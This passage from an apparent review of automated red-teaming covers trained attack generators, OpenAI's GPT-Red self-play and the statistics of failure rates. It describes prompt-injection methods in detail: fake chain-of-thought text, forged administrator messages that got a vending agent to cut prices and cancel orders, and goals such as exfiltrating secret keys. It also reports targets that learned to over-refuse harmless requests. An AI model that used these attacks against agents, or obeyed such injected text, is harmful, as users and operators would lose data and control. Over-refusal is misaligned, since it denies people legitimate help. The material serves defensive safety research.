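The untrained model is the same in the last three rows, yet its failure rate ranges from 18.8% to 31.6% because the three groups used different judges or settings. Such differences also affect a comparison by Bullwinkel and colleagues, who report that their target answers 95.6% of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in a test called XSTest, against 81.2% for AdvGame's. They took the second figure from Paulus and colleagues. The untrained model scored only 82.4% in that group's evaluation, but 95.6% in Bullwinkel and colleagues' own. Within each group's evaluation,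 training changed the score by at most 1.2 points.

The evidence on variety is also mixed. In Self-RedTeam, no tactic exceeded 30% of the test cases, compared with 86.3% for the dominant tactic against a fixed target. The test cases were also much less predictable to the original model (a perplexity of 24.7 instead of 8.6). Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of novelty, though awkward or unnatural text would also raise perplexity. Tava's generators came to produce less varied test cases even when the target was updated. But Tava compared test cases for the same behaviour, while Liu and colleagues compared them across many different requests, where variety is easier to achieve.

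### How much a moving opponent adds

The target would also improve if it trained on a fixed supply of attacks, so a large fall in its failure rate doesn't show that training the generator was worthwhile. Paulus and colleagues checked whether it was by training the generator only to produce the right format. They also changed other parts of the scheme one at a time.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | Do Anything Now (%) |
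|---|---|---|---|
| Full scheme | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Generator not trained to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

(The columns give failure rates on three public collections of jailbreaks.)

Training the generator halved the failure rate on WildJailbreak and made almost no difference on HarmBench. Judging answers in pairs and using the moving average both mattered much more. The untrained generator was still a capable language model that rewrote each request afresh, so this comparison measures the effect of training the generator rather than using one at all.

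In experiments by Liu and colleagues with Qwen2.5 14B, using Self-RedTeam instead of training on a fixed set of attacks lowered the target's failure rate from 50.5% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak and from 8.4% to 6.4% on HarmBench, with no improvement on Do Anything Now. In experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues, using a generator with 14 billion parameters instead of 7 billion lowered the target's failure rate on WildJailbreak from 31.7% to 21.2%. Skipping the generator's initial solo training raised the rate from 21.8% to 32.1%, but with a standard deviation of 17 points over three runs. A stronger opponent seems to produce a safer target, but the gain is moderate and uneven.

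More varied test cases didn't reliably make the target safer either. The version of Self-RedTeam without private reasoning produced the least varied test cases, but on the 14B model its target failed less often on all three collections than the full scheme's target did.

### Does an equilibrium imply a safe target?

Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of their game, a target at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe answer to every possible test case. Let the target's reward $u(x,y)$ be −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, with refusals counted as safe. The proof is by contradiction:

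1. Suppose that, at an equilibrium, the target answers some test case $x_0$ unsafely.
2. The generator could then write $x_0$ every time, which would give the target an average reward of −1. At an equilibrium the generator can't gain by switching, so the target's average must already be −1.
3. The target could refuse everything and get at least 0.
4. The target would therefore gain by switching, so this was not an equilibrium.

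The argument assumes that the target always answers $x_0$ in the same way, but language models normally sample their answers. Suppose a good answer to $x_0$ earns 1 and an unsafe one earns -1, while the target's best response to another request, $x_1$, is to refuse, which earns 0. The generator always writes $x_1$, and the target refuses. If the target would answer $x_0$ unsafely half the time and well otherwise, its average reward there would also be 0. This is an equilibrium despite the 50% failure rate on $x_0$, because the generator gains nothing by switching to $x_0$, and the target can't raise its reward by improving on a request it never receives.

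A KL penalty on the generator rules out this example. The generator then gives some probability to every test case its reference model might write, so the target has to give the best answers it can to all of them. But the target also has a KL penalty, and its optimum multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{u/\beta}$, so unsafe answers become rarer without disappearing. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reward difference of 1, a failure rate of 60% would fall to about 0.007%.

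The trained targets fail far more often than that, so the larger gaps must lie elsewhere. One is the judge, because "safe" in the theorem means safe according to the reward. In *MART*, annotators still found failures in 8.0% of answers when the judge recorded 4.8%.

The theorem also requires a generator that can write anything, but in practice KL penalties and checks on meaning confine it to readable rewordings of the requests in the training data. AdvGame's target failed on 7.2% of HarmBench's requests when attacked with PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising a readable prompt, but on 25.3% when attacked with a gradient search that produces unreadable strings. Paulus and colleagues excluded such strings, arguing that a filter can detect them. Self-RedTeam improved less against an attack that plans over several turns, whose success rate on the 7B model fell from 88% to 80%.

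Finally, training has to reach an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues make clear that the theorem doesn't guarantee it will. At the end of the experiment by Ma and colleagues, generators still succeeded about 10% of the time. By the argument above, a target that refused everything would have done better, so the two populations can't have been at an exact equilibrium, however low the measured exploitability was.

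Liu and colleagues try to connect the theorem to their actual training by treating the extra reward terms as limits on which strategies each side may use. They say that the proof then applies unchanged, but it doesn't quite, because step 3 relies on a target that refuses everything and one of the limits forbids the target to refuse harmless requests. The proof would need the further assumption that some permitted target is safe on every test case.

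### Targets that refuse too much

A target that refuses everything, like the one in the proof, is also a practical problem. If training penalizes only harmful answers, the target can avoid every penalty by refusing everything, which is very easy to learn. *MART* counters this by choosing training answers for helpfulness as well as safety. It left out a curt refusal that scored 0.91 for safety and 0.27 for helpfulness, but included an answer that declined to help with tax evasion and then explained legal ways to save tax.

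Self-RedTeam and AdvGame also have the generator rewrite harmless requests so that they look dangerous, and the target loses reward if it refuses them. This worked well on the Qwen models but less reliably on Llama 3.1 8B. AdvGame's Llama target answered 69.9% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak that resemble jailbreaks, down from 98.8%. Much of its safety therefore came from refusing more. In Self-RedTeam, the same model answered 52.8% when it trained without private reasoning and 93.6% in the full scheme. Self-RedTeam's full scheme also mixes in ordinary conversations to protect the quality of the target's answers. On Qwen2.5 14B, leaving out these conversations lowered the win rate in the chat benchmark from 38.1% to 21.0%.

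Bullwinkel and colleagues give the target harmless requests without having the generator rewrite them. The target could therefore learn the shortcut of helping with plain requests and refusing anything in the generator's style. Because their generators relied heavily on fictional framings, such a target might start refusing to help novelists. With the stronger generator, the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the target answered fell from 99.2% to 88.8%, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

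The near-perfect safety that Yun and colleagues report is the hardest result to interpret. They repair the target by training it to refuse test cases, some of which are reasonable questions, such as whether it is wrong to dislike someone of a different race. Their six benchmarks for side effects cover knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, so a target that had started refusing every question about race or violence could still pass them all.

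## GPT-Red: self-play against production models

In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a generator that it trained against its own production models and then used in training the next one, GPT-5.6. The joint-training schemes described earlier did not involve commercial models. GPT-Red was trained by *self-play*, in which the generator and its targets train against each other at the same time. Wallace and colleagues report that the run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and that no larger safety training run for a language model is on record.

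GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, but it had predecessors. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to look for attacks on its web-browsing agent. Early versions of GPT-Red also supplied attacks for training each production model since GPT-5.2. (OpenAI's announcement says GPT-5.3.)

Most of the work concerns prompt injection. In the *indirect* kind described so far, an attacker plants instructions in an email or a web page. In a *direct* injection, a user types something meant to override higher-ranking instructions, such as those of the developer who built the chatbot. GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful help that the target would normally refuse.

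### What the generator controls

For an indirect injection, GPT-Red is allowed to change one tool response or a few files that the target will read. If the target is searching the web, GPT-Red might replace one search result. If the target is making slides, GPT-Red might alter a market report the user downloaded. It is not allowed to change anything the target has good reason to trust, such as the file where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent.

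GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text it is about to change. It can query the target a limited number of times. Afterwards, it sometimes receives a record of everything the target did, and often the probabilities of the target's tokens.

These rules make GPT-Red stronger than a real attacker in some ways and weaker in others. Someone who plants instructions on a web page rarely knows what the user has asked the agent to do, and won't see the agent's token probabilities. But a real attacker could plant several pages that support one another, which GPT-Red can't do.

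Programs and language models reject test cases that break the rules, such as text that is too long or doesn't fit the format of the tool's normal output. Without these checks, the generator could earn reward by changing things that no outsider controls. Wallace and colleagues consider the checks highly effective, but they base this on reading examples and give no error rate.

### Trying drafts on the target

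GPT-Red has two tools. One is a terminal, where it can write a test case to a file and run code. The other inserts the contents of that file at the assigned place, runs the target, and returns the target's actions along with feedback from judges. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again before submitting a final version.

In one published run, the target had to report the first car brand in a message. GPT-Red wrote a script that ran five versions of a test case five times each. Every version labelled the first brand as something other than part of the message. Four versions misled the target every time, and the fifth did so once. GPT-Red submitted one of the four. The script used far less of its context window than 25 separate tool calls would have.

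In another run, the target was guarding a four-digit PIN. GPT-Red found it by repeatedly dividing the remaining possibilities into groups and working out which group contained the PIN. If each answer from the target identifies which of ten equal groups contains the PIN, four answers are enough to find it among 10,000 possibilities.

### One training iteration

Each iteration has seven steps:

1. The training system picks an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of the target models.
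2. It picks the place where the test case will go, usually a tool call, and a goal that suits the context, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. It passes these to the generator with the background information that the rules allow.
3. The generator tries drafts on the target and submits a final test case. The system discards the target's responses to the drafts, so only the final test case affects the target's training.
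4. The system checks whether the test case is valid. If it isn't, the reward is 0.
5. The system inserts a valid test case at the chosen place, and the target continues its task from there.
6. The environment calculates a reward for each side. The generator's depends on whether it achieved its goal, and the target's on whether it resisted the attack and finished its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

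An invalid test case therefore gets no more reward than a valid one that fails, even if it would have worked. Wallace and colleagues don't name the reinforcement learning algorithm.

Scoring the two sides separately matters most when the target neither obeys the attacker nor does its job. With rewards of 0 and 1 for illustration, an indirect injection can end in three ways:

| What the target does | Generator's reward | Target's reward |
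|---|---|---|
| Ignores the injection and completes its task | 0 | 1 |
| Follows the injection | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the injection but doesn't complete its task | 0 | 0 |

Because of the last row, the generator gains nothing by merely confusing the target. Paulus and colleagues had objected that zero-sum rewards would reward this. The target also can't protect itself by abandoning every task that looks suspicious. For direct injections, the rewards are often symmetric.

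### Turning ordinary tasks into tests

OpenAI already had many tasks for training its models to browse, write code and use office software. The system turns one of these tasks into a test by interrupting the target when it calls a tool and letting the generator edit part of the result. The supply of tests then grows with the supply of ordinary tasks, and the target learns to resist attacks in the same kinds of work it is learning to do.

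| Environment | What the generator may change |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | The text of one website |
| Email and calendar services | An email body or a calendar description |
| Other software tools | The output of one tool that reads outside content |
| Coding | Selected local files, or one tool response |
| Screenshots | An advertisement or comment block on a web page |
| Documents and search results with images | One image, which it replaces or adds |
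| Direct injection | One message that ranks below the target's instructions |
| Jailbreaks | The user's side of the conversation |

In the two visual environments, GPT-Red can use an image generator. A replacement image must keep the facts the user's task depends on. In one example, GPT-Red produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt that also contained a web address for sending out the user's data.

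In the direct injection tasks, a program can usually check whether the generator or the target won. The target might have instructions never to reveal a PIN, or always to answer in a particular data format, and the generator wins if the target breaks one of them.

Jailbreaks need a looser judge, which uses a rubric to score how close the target's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. Training pushes the generator to raise this score and the target to lower it. Two filters make the judge harder to exploit. One rejects test cases in which the user supplies the harmful material and asks only for something like a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new. The other rejects test cases that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

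### Controlled comparisons

The full run has no control, because nobody repeated it with part of the method removed. Wallace and colleagues tested most of their design choices in smaller experiments with direct injections. In these experiments, the generator was an internal OpenAI model trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse, and the target was a GPT-5 model (a small one in the self-play runs).

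The first experiment compared two ways of using a fixed number of queries, with a generator that received no further training. The generator either wrote independent test cases or revised its work after seeing how the target responded. Revising succeeded on more tasks, and its lead grew as the number of allowed queries increased.

Next they trained targets against three kinds of generator: a fixed one, a fixed one that could test drafts, and one that trained alongside the target. The target that trained alongside its generator improved fastest and finished as the most robust. This benefit was more consistent than the one Paulus and colleagues found with AdvGame. However, the robustness score averages over tests whose attacks come mostly from OpenAI's own trained generators, which probably favors a target trained against a similar one.

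In a third experiment, Wallace and colleagues tested whether the two models were repeating old tactics during joint training instead of improving. They saved copies of both models during training and ran the saved generators against the saved targets. Later generators did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the target. If the generator had been forgetting its old tactics, it should have become worse against the early targets. The simplest attacks appeared early in training, and some of the strongest appeared only late.

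They also trained the generator against a fixed target. It became good at attacking that target but did worse on others, and it was more likely to settle on a few tactics. They don't publish figures for this.

In preliminary self-play runs with a single target, the generator often narrowed, much as Tava's generators did, even though the target was being updated. Training against many targets helped, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack.

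For example, suppose there are nine targets, each with a different tactic that works on it 80% of the time, while every other tactic works 10% of the time. A generator that uses one tactic on all nine succeeds about 18% of the time. A generator that first tests some drafts to find which tactic works on each target, then uses that tactic, can approach 80%. The targets need to have different weaknesses, because adapting would earn no extra reward if one tactic worked equally well on all nine. The generator also needs a way to probe them, which the draft-testing tool provides.

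Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed targets, then tried the test cases that had worked on one target against the other eight. Many failed, so the generator had evidently fitted its attacks to particular targets.

That doesn't tell us how varied GPT-Red's attacks on a single target are. Its developers describe the finished model as highly diverse even within one environment, but they publish no measure of variety, such as embedding distance or the number of distinct successful tactics. This is a serious gap because other generators have often narrowed their range of attacks.

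### People, GPT-5.5 and a vending machine

To compare GPT-Red with human attackers, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of the 2025 prompt-injection contest, removed the human attacks, and had GPT-Red write new ones. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. In OpenAI's announcement, Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

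These figures may overstate how well GPT-Red does relative to people, because it could test drafts on GPT-5.1 before submitting anything. Testing drafts also helped GPT-5.5 considerably on the same scenarios. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may also find kinds of attack, or entire scenarios, that GPT-Red would not consider.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more informative about the effect of training, because GPT-Red started from the same model. GPT-Red succeeded more often with an equal number of queries to the target, and it also tended to make more queries. Some of its advantage may come from a greater tendency to attempt attacks rather than greater skill at them, since GPT-5.5 is a safety-trained product and OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for writing attacks.

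A second test used ten data-theft scenarios that neither GPT-Red nor GPT-5.5 had trained on. The target was OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.4 mini. Each attacker made three independent runs, in which it could take the scenarios in any order and apply what it had learned in one to the next. The two progressed at a similar rate on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to find successful attacks. Ten scenarios are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the pattern suggests that training helped most where prompting alone was not enough.

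The third test was against a live system. Vendy, an AI agent built by the company Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers on the messaging service Slack, sets prices and orders stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red three goals:

- cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the minimum
- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50
- cancel another customer's order

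GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then achieved all three against the real agent. Forged details made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested in July.

GPT-Red had access to a description of Vendy and to the tool calls of a simulated agent that closely resembled the real one. It therefore had more information than most outsiders would, although Wallace and colleagues present this as a test with incomplete knowledge of the target. The trial shows that attacks can carry over from a good simulation to a working product. But it covered a single system and had no comparison attacker, so it doesn't show how much GPT-Red's training contributed.

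### GPT-5.6 after training

OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, and held some material back to test whether the model's resistance to attacks would generalise. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's indirect attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each area, and the whole area of agentic coding, out of training.

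The results vary enormously from test to test. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, of which Sol is the most capable.

| Test | Source of the attacks | GPT-5.6's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Broad set of direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% (Sol) |
| Direct injections with fake reasoning | An earlier OpenAI generator | 4.1% |
| Contest scenarios, with new attacks | GPT-Red, using the draft-testing tool | Below 4% |
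| Strongest indirect attacks, unseen datasets and coding | GPT-Red | From 11% to just under 50% |
| 2025 contest attacks | People | 0%, after correction of one grading error |

The fourth row shows GPT-5.6's worst results and is perhaps the most informative. Its attacks are either harder than anything GPT-5.6 trained on or come from kinds of task it hadn't practised, and some sets still succeeded almost half the time. However, the stronger half of the attacks was deliberately chosen to be hard, and some recorded failures come from ambiguous tasks or grading errors.

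The contest result in the third row is an average over attempts, so it isn't comparable to GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1, which is a share of scenarios. The same exercise showed steady progress between OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.3. It left out the extra defences around a deployed model, which would make real attacks harder.

The second row shows the most striking improvement: resistance to *fake chain-of-thought* attacks rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. In these attacks, the planted text imitates the private reasoning that the target writes before it acts. It may cite a made-up policy and conclude that the target should run some command, and the target then treats this conclusion as its own. An early version of GPT-Red discovered the technique, and another research group found it independently.

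GPT-5.1 is a weak baseline, however. OpenAI had trained it to put its developer's instructions above a user's, but had not trained it against a strong generator, and released several production models between it and GPT-5.6. The gain therefore combines the effects of GPT-Red, its precursors and every other change in training over that period. Wallace and colleagues also compare Sol with OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier. Sol had one-sixth as many failures as that model on the hardest direct-injection test. This comparison is a better guide to one step of progress, although the earlier model had also trained on attacks from a precursor of GPT-Red.

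Some of the direct attacks exploited the grading instead of the target. In one example, the target's instructions forbade emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the generator asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counted Chinese characters as forbidden symbols and recorded a failure, though most people would say the target did nothing wrong. Wallace and colleagues call this a common trick. The car-brand example is also debatable, because the generator took advantage of the phrase "the attacker's message" in the target's instructions.

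Attacks of this kind make up one of the six benchmarks on which GPT-5.6 beat GPT-5.1. Its higher score there may come partly from learning how the graders interpret ambiguous rules. Rewarding a target for avoiding such "failures" could also teach it to refuse reasonable requests. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary abilities and did not become robust by refusing more, but the GPT-Red paper contains no scores for either claim.

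### Later models and outside tests

In August, OpenAI added GPT-Red results to GPT-5.6's system card, the safety report that accompanies the model. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest. The differences are small, and may arise because less capable agents are worse at carrying out an attacker's instructions. OpenAI warns that a model that does less is naturally harder to attack.

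Those results don't cover the versions of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT that month. Their system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use, whereas Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 at high settings. For prompt injection, the card reports only an older test on connected services. Sol scored 100%, but a version of its predecessor had already done so, so the test could not show any improvement.

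According to the same card, Sol and Luna did about as well as recent predecessors against multi-turn jailbreaks. This is consistent with GPT-Red's training, which included relatively few jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks or images. The GPT-Red attacks that OpenAI used for GPT-5.6 were prompt injections, and any benefit from them doesn't seem to have extended to multi-turn jailbreaks.

OpenAI continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, cutting the failure rate by a factor of about 18. Resistance to its direct attacks reached 99.99%.

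GPT-Red both supplied attacks for training these models and wrote the tests, so a low failure rate could mean that the target is robust in general or only against the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to write. For jailbreaks, the card reports two kinds of test meant to distinguish these possibilities. Half the prompts in the fixed tests came from a generator that had contributed nothing to the training data, and the attackers in the multi-turn tests were also new to the model. Astra did better than earlier models in both, which is useful evidence of general robustness, although OpenAI also built or chose these attackers.

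Outsiders can't repeat the experiments with GPT-Red itself, because OpenAI keeps it internal so that criminals can't use its skills. The closest thing to an independent check is a test of Astra on 1,810 indirect attacks, which the security company Gray Swan ran with OpenAI. Gray Swan selected the attacks from contests it held in early 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed within 15 attempts per scenario was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

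The result for Sol is sobering, given that GPT-5.6 had resisted every human attack from the 2025 contest. The newer attacks may be harder, since they are a curated set and cover more kinds of work. Even so, the model's perfect score on the 2025 attacks was a poor predictor of how it would handle the newer ones.

Astra is clearly better, but the improvement is much smaller than in OpenAI's test. If all attempts succeeded independently and at the same rate, 27.0% and 8.5% over 15 attempts would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a 3.5-fold reduction instead of an 18-fold one. Differences between the two sets of attacks could explain the smaller improvement, but one would also expect it if Astra had partly learned to resist GPT-Red in particular. Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled, so if Sol ran without them, training accounts for even less of the improvement.

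## What a trained generator's failure rate measures

The published failure rates for GPT-6 Astra range from 0.01%, for GPT-Red's direct injections, to 8.5%, for Gray Swan's attacks with up to 15 attempts per scenario. These figures don't contradict each other, because a failure rate depends on the generator, target, judge and budget.

These figures measure how often the target fails on the generator's inputs, not how often it will fail on users' inputs. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the target fails on input $x$, $p(x)$ the probability that the generator writes $x$, and $u(x)$ the probability that a user writes $x$. The generator's failure rate is $\sum_x p(x)f(x)$, and the users' failure rate is $\sum_x u(x)f(x)$. Training the generator changes $p$ to raise the first sum, but it has no effect on the second unless someone then repairs the target.

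### Converting one rate into the other

In principle, a tester can recover the users' rate from the generator's test cases by *importance sampling*, which gives each failure a weight:

$$\sum_x u(x)f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\frac{u(x)}{p(x)}\,f(x)\right]$$

If the generator writes an input ten times as often as users do, a failure on that input counts as a tenth of a failure. The formula requires the generator's probability $p(x)$ to be above zero for every input that users write and the target can fail on. This usually holds, because language models give almost any text some probability, but the probability may be so small that the generator would almost never write the input in practice.

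Suppose inputs come in three kinds:

| Kind of input | Share of users' messages (%) | Share of the generator's test cases (%) | Target fails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborate role-play | 0.001 | 90 | 80 |
| Health question | 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Anything else | 98.999 | 9.99 | 0 |

The generator's failure rate is 72% and the users' is 0.0208%, almost all of it from health questions. A tester who runs 1,000 test cases will probably see about 720 failures, all on role-play. Each has a weight of about 0.000011, so the estimate of the users' rate is 0.0008%, which is 26 times too low. The usual standard error would be only 2% of that estimate, so it wouldn't reveal the mistake. In one run in 500, a failure on a health question appears with a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to 10%, about 480 times too high. The method is right on average, but almost every result is badly wrong. *Rare Event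 Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this problem as under-coverage.

If a tenth of the test inputs are ordinary user messages drawn from $u$, no weight can exceed 10. But in this example the tester would still need about 4.6 million inputs to see 100 failures on health questions, compared with 500,000 if they sampled only user messages. The trained generator makes the estimate worse because its inputs target a different fault from the one users encounter.

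The approach can work when the sampler learns to cover the right failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured rare errors on school mathematics problems, using templates with about 100,000 variations each. Their sampler repeatedly shifts probability towards the names and numbers that occur in failed problems, weighting each failure by $u/p$ as it learns. Errors were highly concentrated, and on one template 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. At best, the method needed 156 times fewer problems than uniform sampling for the same precision, though many of the gains were below fivefold. It could also distinguish models that all scored above 99.9%, such as two with error rates of 0.025% and 0.061% on one template.

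Kim and colleagues knew $u(x)$ exactly, because they had defined every variation as equally likely. Nobody knows the probability that a user will type a given message. A language model trained on logged conversations could estimate this probability roughly, but errors in the estimate would directly affect the weights.

The problem is easier for a single fixed message, because both distributions then come from language models with known probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a second model and reweights them to estimate how often the target would fail. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the target and repeatedly shift the sampling budget towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. Such methods can show that the target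 fails on a generated test case once in a million answers, but not how often anyone will send that test case.

### When no test case fails

If the true failure rate is $q$, then $n$ independent test cases all pass with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $q$ gives the 95% upper bound:

$$q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which recommends the rule to surgeons, traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, where no failures means a failure rate of at most 0.57%. A model that fails on one request in 1,000 would still pass all 520 about 59% of the time.

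The bound covers only the distribution that the test cases came from. Kaur points out that without an assumption linking the test to deployment, the bound places no limit on the failure rate in deployment, since the failures could all lie in a region that the test almost never samples. Narrowing makes this a practical concern. If a generator produces only questions about invisibility, 1,000 passes bound the target's failure rate on those questions at 0.3% but don't bound it on other subjects. In Slingshot, the trained generator found no failures in Claude 3 Haiku, although the same generator had made the model fail 1.2% of the time before training.

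The test cases must also be independent. Five attempts at each of 104 goals make 520 test cases, but attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together. With $m$ attempts per goal and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, $n$ test cases are equivalent to roughly $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce 520 to about 173 and triple the bound to 1.7%. Kaur recommends this formula only as an approximation, and recommends modeling the dependence for published intervals. When a generator revises its drafts after seeing the target's answers, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many queries it contains.

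A campaign that finds no failure is stronger evidence that the target is acceptable if the generator is known to succeed against unsafe models. Suppose the generator finds a failure in 90% of campaigns against unsafe models and in 10% of campaigns against acceptable ones. One campaign without a failure then divides the odds that the target is unsafe by nine. If the rate against acceptable models is 85% instead, the odds fall by only a third. A tester can estimate the rate against unsafe models by running the generator on a model with a known fault, but Kaur found that laboratories almost never report doing this. The rate against acceptable models is harder to estimate because someone has to decide which models are acceptable.

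### Forecasting from a fixed distribution of queries

Jones and colleagues estimate the risk at deployment without training a generator. They sample queries from a fixed distribution, measure $f(x)$ for each, and extrapolate from the worst few. The idea is that a query can have a small but measurable chance of causing a failure even if none of the answers sampled so far was a failure.

Let $Q(n)$ be the failure probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large $n$

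$$-\log Q(n)\approx c\,n^{-k}$$

with constants $c$ and $k$ that Jones and colleagues fit to the ten highest values in the sample. Each tenfold increase in $n$ therefore multiplies $-\log Q$ by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a failure probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 0.75, so the forecast is $10^{-4.5}$ for 10,000 queries and about $10^{-3.4}$, or one in 2,400, for 100,000.

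In the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Sampling enough answers to each query would have taken too much compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability that the model would answer with one specific harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

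The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, which implies that the other 28% of forecasts were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for this method. In 75% of cases in a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which sampled full answers and searched them for a keyword, the method correctly predicted whether any query would work more than half the time.

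These forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, only in larger numbers. Here, one prompted model generated the queries. Developers could use logged traffic instead, but future traffic may differ as attackers adapt and users find new uses. The longest forecasts also covered only about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six.

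Training a generator changes the distribution of test cases until failures are common, whereas forecasting keeps the distribution fixed and estimates what more samples would contain. Jones and colleagues note that optimisation can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place. Unlike a forecast, which gives only a probability, a trained generator can still give the developer a concrete failure to fix.

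Jones and colleagues also used forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common answer. Accuracy rose to 79% when the options differed by more than a factor of 100.

### Choices that change the number

The number of attempts can affect an attack's success rate more than the method does. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of requests and a gradient search on 31%. The first method got 392 answers to each request and counted the most successful one, while the second got only one answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

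Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 requests from an earlier study and sent them to Llama 2 7B without any attack. The earlier study had reported a 31% success rate with one answer per request. With 50 answers per request at a high sampling temperature, the rate was 83%. The best of the earlier study's 17 attacks had reached 88% with about 50 attempts, scored by a similar but not identical judge. A generator scored on its best of many attempts should therefore have to beat repeating the unmodified request with the same number of queries.

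Allowing more attempts can reverse the ranking of two methods. A generator that always succeeds on 30% of goals and never on the rest scores 30% however often it tries. One with a 10% chance of success per attempt on every goal scores 10% after one attempt and 79% after 15. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ADV-LLM, a trained generator, was ahead on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, but simple random changes to the text of the request had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

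Feng and colleagues also predict the result of a large budget from a small one. If $S_n$ is the share of goals that succeed at least once in $n$ attempts, then

$$1-S_N\approx(1-S_n)\left(\frac nN\right)^{a}$$

where $a$ comes from fitting a distribution to the success rates of individual goals. It is small when many goals are almost impossible. With $S_{100}=60\%$ and $a=0.3$, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 80%. Their predictions for 1,000 attempts from 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simple baseline.

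Final attempts account for only some of the queries a generator uses. A generator that tests drafts uses extra queries for each test case, and any trained generator has already used many during training. Wallace and colleagues account well for the drafts in their test on ten data-theft scenarios, where they plot successes against the total number of tokens the attacker has used. Training queries are harder to allocate, since the same training might serve one test or thousands.

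Readers can also confuse the share of prompts that fail with the share of answers that fail. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which found problems with four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. The share of harmful answers would be closer to what users experience, because they receive individual answers.

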